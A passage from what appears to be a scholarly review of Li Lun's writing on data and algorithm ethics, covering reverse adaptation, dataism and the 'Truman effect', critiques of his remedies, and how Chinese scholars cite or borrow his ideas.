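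The move from step 4 to step 5 needs more support. People with different feeds may lose touch, but they also use algorithms to find others who share a rare illness or an obscure hobby. There is also some evidence against a fragmented reality. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) mention a study by Yu Guoming and Fang Keren, who used a 2019 survey of Chinese media habits and found that algorithms had not caused "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them.

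As a remedy, Li and Liu recommend an ethical attitude of reflecting on reverse adaptation, getting beyond it and aiming at a good life of "harmonious resonance" (和谐共鸣), to protect what is essential to human existence.

### Winner and Rosa

The paper's two main terms probably come from earlier sources, although its abstract names neither source. The American political theorist Langdon Winner used "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) to describe how people adjust their ends to fit the available means. He meant mainly large technical systems and the organisations that run them, which come to pursue whatever their equipment does well. Li and Liu apply the idea to the wishes and habits of individuals.

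"Resonance" is the central term of the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. For Rosa, people are in resonance with something, such as a piece of music or a friend, when it moves them, they respond, and the encounter changes them. He treats resonance as the opposite of alienation and thinks nobody can produce it on demand. A feed that always matches its user's taste is closer to an echo than to resonance.

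The word "harmonious" doesn't fit Rosa's idea of resonance well, because he insists that resonance differs from harmony and needs something that can contradict us. It fits better if Li and Liu mean harmony as described in the *Analects* of Confucius, where the good person seeks harmony without sameness. That reading would also explain their worry about culture, since adapting to the same algorithm may make people more alike without bringing them closer together.

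### Adaptation and ordinary learning

People adapt to their tools all the time, and much of this is learning. A violin student trains her fingers to suit the instrument, and after some years she wants to play music she once found dull. Her aims have changed to fit the means, as in Winner's definition of reverse adaptation, but few people would call this a loss.

A better way to distinguish the student's case from the cook's is to ask whether each would approve of the change in her wishes if she knew how it came about. The student can say what she now hears in the music, while the cook might be dismayed to learn that the app promotes whichever recipes keep people scrolling. Asking whether a wish is "original" does not separate the two cases, because even before the cook had the app, her tastes came from her parents, her friends and advertising.

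This test has a weakness, because the person who approves has already changed. If the app has dulled the cook's curiosity, she may not miss being curious. A partial solution is to ask people again after a month without the recommendations. Li and Liu could also appeal to a standard that does not depend on anyone's approval, and they seem to want one, since they write about how people ought to be. They would then need to say what that standard is and why a cook who likes her app should accept it.

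It is also doubtful that people adapt without noticing. In *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?*, Longo (2025) describes how users gradually become aware of algorithms, beginning with vague feelings and ending with their own theories of how the feed works. This philosophical analysis does not measure how many users are aware, but it allows for something between ignorance and knowledge. Xu and Cheng surveyed Chinese users about companies' algorithms and found that users' concerns conflicted with their behavior. If so, many people who adapt to algorithms already know enough about them to be concerned.

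### Attitude and control

That finding is a problem for Li and Liu's remedy. If users worry about algorithms but carry on as before, more reflection may only make them worry more. Users also need a way to act on a reflective attitude. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Without that option, a reflective user could only delete the app.

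Even the switch is of little use to some people. A guesthouse owner whose customers all book through one platform must adapt to its ranking or lose them, whatever his attitude. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, argues that attempts to make algorithms fairer and more transparent fail because they ignore the power structure around them. This argument applies even more strongly to a change of attitude, which alters neither the power structure nor the algorithm.

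*制度性赋权* (2026) calls for institutions that compel platforms to make public values a core objective of their systems. This would cover the guesthouse owner's case, but it raises the question of who decides what those values are. Zhang Haizhu's article in the 2023 special issue proposes participatory design, in which the people an algorithm affects help to shape it. Gu and Guo want government, companies and community groups to share the work, and they consider the efforts of all three limited so far.

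Li and Liu could accept any of these proposals, and their attitude would still be useful, because regulators who want platforms to serve users' real aims need users who can say what those aims are. But the guesthouse owner already knows what he wants, and his problem is that the platform controls the ranking.

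## How Chinese scholars have used Li's work

Xu Meng cites Li and Zhang's article on algorithmic injustice to disagree with its approach. The other scholars whose use of Li is easiest to trace are more sympathetic to his work, and borrow his division of AI ethics, his picture of the data mega-machine or his practical advice. They do not always cite him where they draw on him most.

### The four branches in Xie and colleagues' review

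For their 2019 review of AI ethics, Xie and colleagues, who work in management studies, selected 298 articles from 1997 to 2018. They arranged their discussion under the same four headings as Li and Sun's paper: moral philosophy, moral algorithms, design ethics and social ethics. They credit Li with the scheme but cite a talk he gave in 2018 at a national symposium on cyberethics and AI ethics. They mention neither Sun nor the paper.

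They may have heard the talk before they saw the paper. But the citation can mislead readers, because the only work by Li in their references is the "Truman effect" paper. Anyone who looks up "Li Lun (2018)" there will find three pages on dataism and no record of the talk.

Xie and colleagues also change what the headings cover. Li and Sun use "moral algorithms" for algorithms that guide a machine's own decisions, whereas Xie and colleagues use the heading mainly for algorithmic discrimination. They trace this discrimination to designers' choices and flawed data. Their remedies include a "discrimination index" in machine learning and closer attention to groups that designers tend to overlook.

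Xie and colleagues instead discuss the machine's own moral decisions under design ethics, where they compare two ways of building morality into a machine. In the top-down approach, designers program the rules of a moral theory. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns to respond well from the situations it encounters, without a theory to reason from. They report that researchers have combined the two. Their examples of programs with explicit principles are Michael Anderson's "Jeremy", which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and "W.D.", which follows the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties.

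In their closing diagram, Xie and colleagues rename the second branch "algorithm ethics" (算法伦理). The new name better fits what they put in the branch. A bank's lending program can treat one district unfairly without containing any moral rules, so "moral algorithm" would be an odd name for that problem. But the change leaves Li and Sun's original topic without its own branch.

Xie and colleagues also put the four branches in order. They treat moral philosophy and algorithms as the general questions, social ethics as the problems that arise in particular areas of life, and design ethics as part of the solution, together with government strategy and company policy. This extends Li's scheme and probably makes it more useful to a manager who wants to know what to do. But the order is a little too neat, because some of the problems also start in design, as their own account of discrimination shows.

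### The Truman effect with and without a footnote

Xie and colleagues also draw on Li in their section on privacy. They write that the abuse of data could, at the extreme, produce a data mega-machine whose ideology is dataism. Dataism calls for absolute sharing of data, which may make society more efficient. But people may lose their freedom if the mega-machine becomes free, resulting in the Truman effect. These terms all come from Li's 2018 paper, but they do not cite him in this passage.

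Xie and colleagues explain the Truman effect in a note as a violation of consumers' autonomy that happens entirely without their knowledge. In the film everyone except Truman is an actor, but in the data machine, they write, everyone is both Truman and an actor, and nobody is himself. This helps the comparison work even though ordinary life has no director. A woman who posts a photograph of a dinner party gives a platform information about her guests, and they give it information about her on other evenings, so each helps to run the studio in which the others live. Without a citation, it is impossible to tell whether this reading is Li's or Xie and colleagues' own.

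Their remedies are also close to Li's. They want transparent algorithms, data sharing under rules, and a data ethics centred on human rights. They add technical measures such as anonymisation and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included.

Xie and colleagues also want to eliminate "data silos", separate stores of data that their owners do not connect. This is harder to reconcile with a fear of the mega-machine, which grows by joining separate records, such as those of a phone company and a supermarket. Whether eliminating silos would feed a mega-machine depends on the rules for sharing data, which they do not spell out. They accept that the approaches they list have both advantages and disadvantages, and leave the question open.

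When they do cite Li on data, they cite him for a different point, that designers should pay more attention to a free relationship between people and data. They also list him among the leaders of 26 national research projects related to AI ethics.

Yang is even more dependent on Li. The article on information value, which first appeared in the journal *China Media Technology* in 2021, has 14 references, and four of them are to Li's work:

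- Yang cites the "Truman effect" paper for the observation that the market in data still lacks effective restraints.
- A second reference to the same paper supports the point that algorithms express opinions in the form of mathematics or code.
- From a 2018 article by Li, Sun Baoxue and Li Bo, Yang takes the advice that developers should build safety, benefit and inclusiveness into their designs and make responsibilities clear.
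- From a 2017 article by Li and Li Bo, Yang takes the advice that platforms should meet their responsibilities and that the internet giants should discipline themselves.

Yang adopts all of this, but neither reference to the "Truman effect" paper concerns dataism or the Truman effect. Yang writes, without a citation, that leaks of personal data leave people living as if in *The Truman Show*. The remark about algorithms and opinions resembles a well-known one by the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who called models opinions embedded in mathematics, so Li may not be its original source.

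The advice from the two older articles is more useful for understanding Li. Both titles concern the ethics of developing the value of information, and the 2018 title includes the phrase "mechanism framework". So Li had turned to the subject of his national project years before he and Liu recommended an ethical attitude. A weakness of the 2017 advice is that a company that profits from gathering too much data has little reason to discipline itself. Yang partly makes up for this by also asking for laws and supervision.

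### Data domination

*Analysis and Resolution of "Data Domination" from the Perspective of Modernity* (Wen and Wang, 2025) cites Li and Huang's article on humanist data ethics. Wen and Wang are both at the School of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang. They define "data domination" (数据宰制) as a condition in which people depend so heavily on data technology that it arranges and defines their lives and may dissolve their autonomy. Their word for "arranges", 摆置, is also a Chinese translation of *stellen*, Martin Heidegger's term for how modern technology sets everything in place as a resource.

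Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. Reason develops until it turns against the people it was meant to serve. The technical reason of the modern age, which looks for efficient means, leads directly and inevitably to data domination.
2. The result is a crisis both in ideas and in practice. In ideas, dataism rebels against modernity. In practice, the power that comes with data escapes control.
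3. People can end data domination by joining technical reason to humanism and by placing institutional limits on data power. Technology would then serve the free and all-round development of human beings.

The first and third steps seem to conflict, because institutions cannot prevent an inevitable result. Wen and Wang could reply that the result is inevitable only while technical reason operates alone, which is why they want to add humanism to it. The claim that dataism both grows out of modernity and rebels against it is similarly puzzling. One answer is that dataists keep modernity's trust in calculation but give up its belief in the self-governing individual.

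Wen and Wang add a historical explanation of dataism and say more about power than Li and Huang do. This usefully extends the humanist position, because a legal limit on what a platform may do with its ranking could help a guesthouse owner who depends on it.

It is less clear whether their humanism comes from Li. The free and all-round development of human beings is Marx's ideal, and Wen and Wang cite *Capital*, *The Poverty of Philosophy* and a study of how platforms control food-delivery riders. Li and Huang's article is ninth of their 28 references, close to Harari's *Homo Deus*. If the references are numbered in order of citation, as they usually are in Chinese journals, Wen and Wang probably cite the article to describe dataism rather than to support the remedy.

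Data domination also resembles reverse adaptation, but Wen and Wang are unlikely to have borrowed the idea from Li and Liu. Wen and Wang submitted their article in December 2023, more than a year before Li and Liu published theirs in January 2025.

Li and Huang's article also appears in the references of a later piece on algorithms in 伦理学研究, the journal that published their article. The later piece's author and title are unidentified, but its references run into 2024 and include works on ChatGPT, superintelligence and synthetic data. Li and Huang's article is listed just before a paper on whether AI developers will run out of training data. Their 2019 critique of dataism has therefore reached the discussion of generative AI, though the reference list does not show whether the later author agrees with it.

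### Citations of the volume

Wen and Wang also cite pages 10 and 11 of the volume 数据伦理与算法伦理. They give its publisher as Science Press in Beijing and its year as 2019, two details that were otherwise missing. If they are right, the book has the same publisher and year as Li's 人工智能与大数据伦理, which makes the two even easier to confuse.

The volume is 25th in Wen and Wang's reference list, just before *Moralizing Technology* by the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that designers should take responsibility for how their products shape people's moral choices. Because the volume appears so late in the list, Wen and Wang probably draw on it for their remedy. They name only Li in the reference, so it is unclear whether he or a contributor wrote those pages.

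No review of the volume has been found. Yang divides the risks of AI into data ethics and algorithm ethics, as the volume's title does, but does not include the book among the 14 references.

### Surveys and readers abroad

In *Multidisciplinary Intersection and Multi-Scenario Embedding*, Zhang, Li and Pei (2025) review research on data ethics in China and elsewhere. This Li is Li Zhuozhuo of Soochow University, not Li Lun. They do not name Li Lun in their abstract, but few reviewers name anyone there, so the omission is not evidence about his standing.

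One of their recommendations still applies to Li, which is that scholars should connect research on how people handle data with research on how they ought to handle it. Li writes mostly about what people ought to do, but surveys of users are relevant to some of his claims, such as his claim that people adapt to algorithms without noticing.

*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou, 2022), written in Japanese, introduces Chinese research on AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021. Li published the "Truman effect" paper, the paper with Sun on the four branches and the article with Huang in those years, but Hou does not mention him. Hou's references do include one article from 伦理学研究 and another from the journal of Li's own university, both places where one might expect to find Li's work.

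The most likely explanation is Hou's choice of topics. The survey is openly selective and concentrates on whether AI can be a subject in its own right and on what Confucian thought can contribute. It gives little attention to anyone's work on privacy and data rights.

Hou does describe one debate about moral algorithms. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed three rules for robots, based on virtues in the *Analects*. A robot must first carry out its assigned role. If it has another option, it must not treat people in the ways they would least want. Within those limits, it must help people become better and refuse to help them do wrong. A self-driving car that followed these rules would protect its passengers, because that is its role.

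Wu Tongli objected that a car might reasonably put a pregnant pedestrian or a child first. Fang Xudong thought a robot devoted to its role could become morally indifferent, and contrasted this with the *Mencius*, in which anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity. Li and Sun's scheme covers this whole dispute, but neither side needed it to argue its case.

English readers are unlikely to come across Li's name. Xie and colleagues' English summary lists the four branches without mentioning him. Yang's article is available in machine translation, but the translated title of the "Truman effect" paper uses "data machines", so a search for "data mega-machine" would miss it. Other scholars abroad may well have used his work under yet another translation.

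### What a citation count can show

A publication's citation count is the number of works in a database that list it as a reference. CNKI is the obvious source for Li's counts, but they rise as the database adds new articles, so a figure without a date means little. A high count is reasonable evidence that other scholars found a paper and thought it worth citing. Counts are most informative for comparing papers of similar age in the same field, and Li and Liu's paper has had seven years less than the "Truman effect" paper to collect citations.

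Citation counts are a poor guide to Li's influence, because scholars often use his ideas without citing the papers that contain them, or cite his papers for other points. Xie and colleagues organised much of their review around the four branches, but credited a talk rather than Li and Sun's paper. They cited the "Truman effect" paper, but not where they used its main ideas. Yang also cited that paper, for points that have little to do with its thesis.

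A citation count also gives every citation equal weight. Xu Meng's disagreement with Li and Zhang counts as much as Yang's agreement with Li, although Xu engaged with the argument and Yang mainly repeated advice. The figures are even less reliable for the edited volume, because one scholar may cite a chapter under its author's name and another may cite the same pages under Li's.
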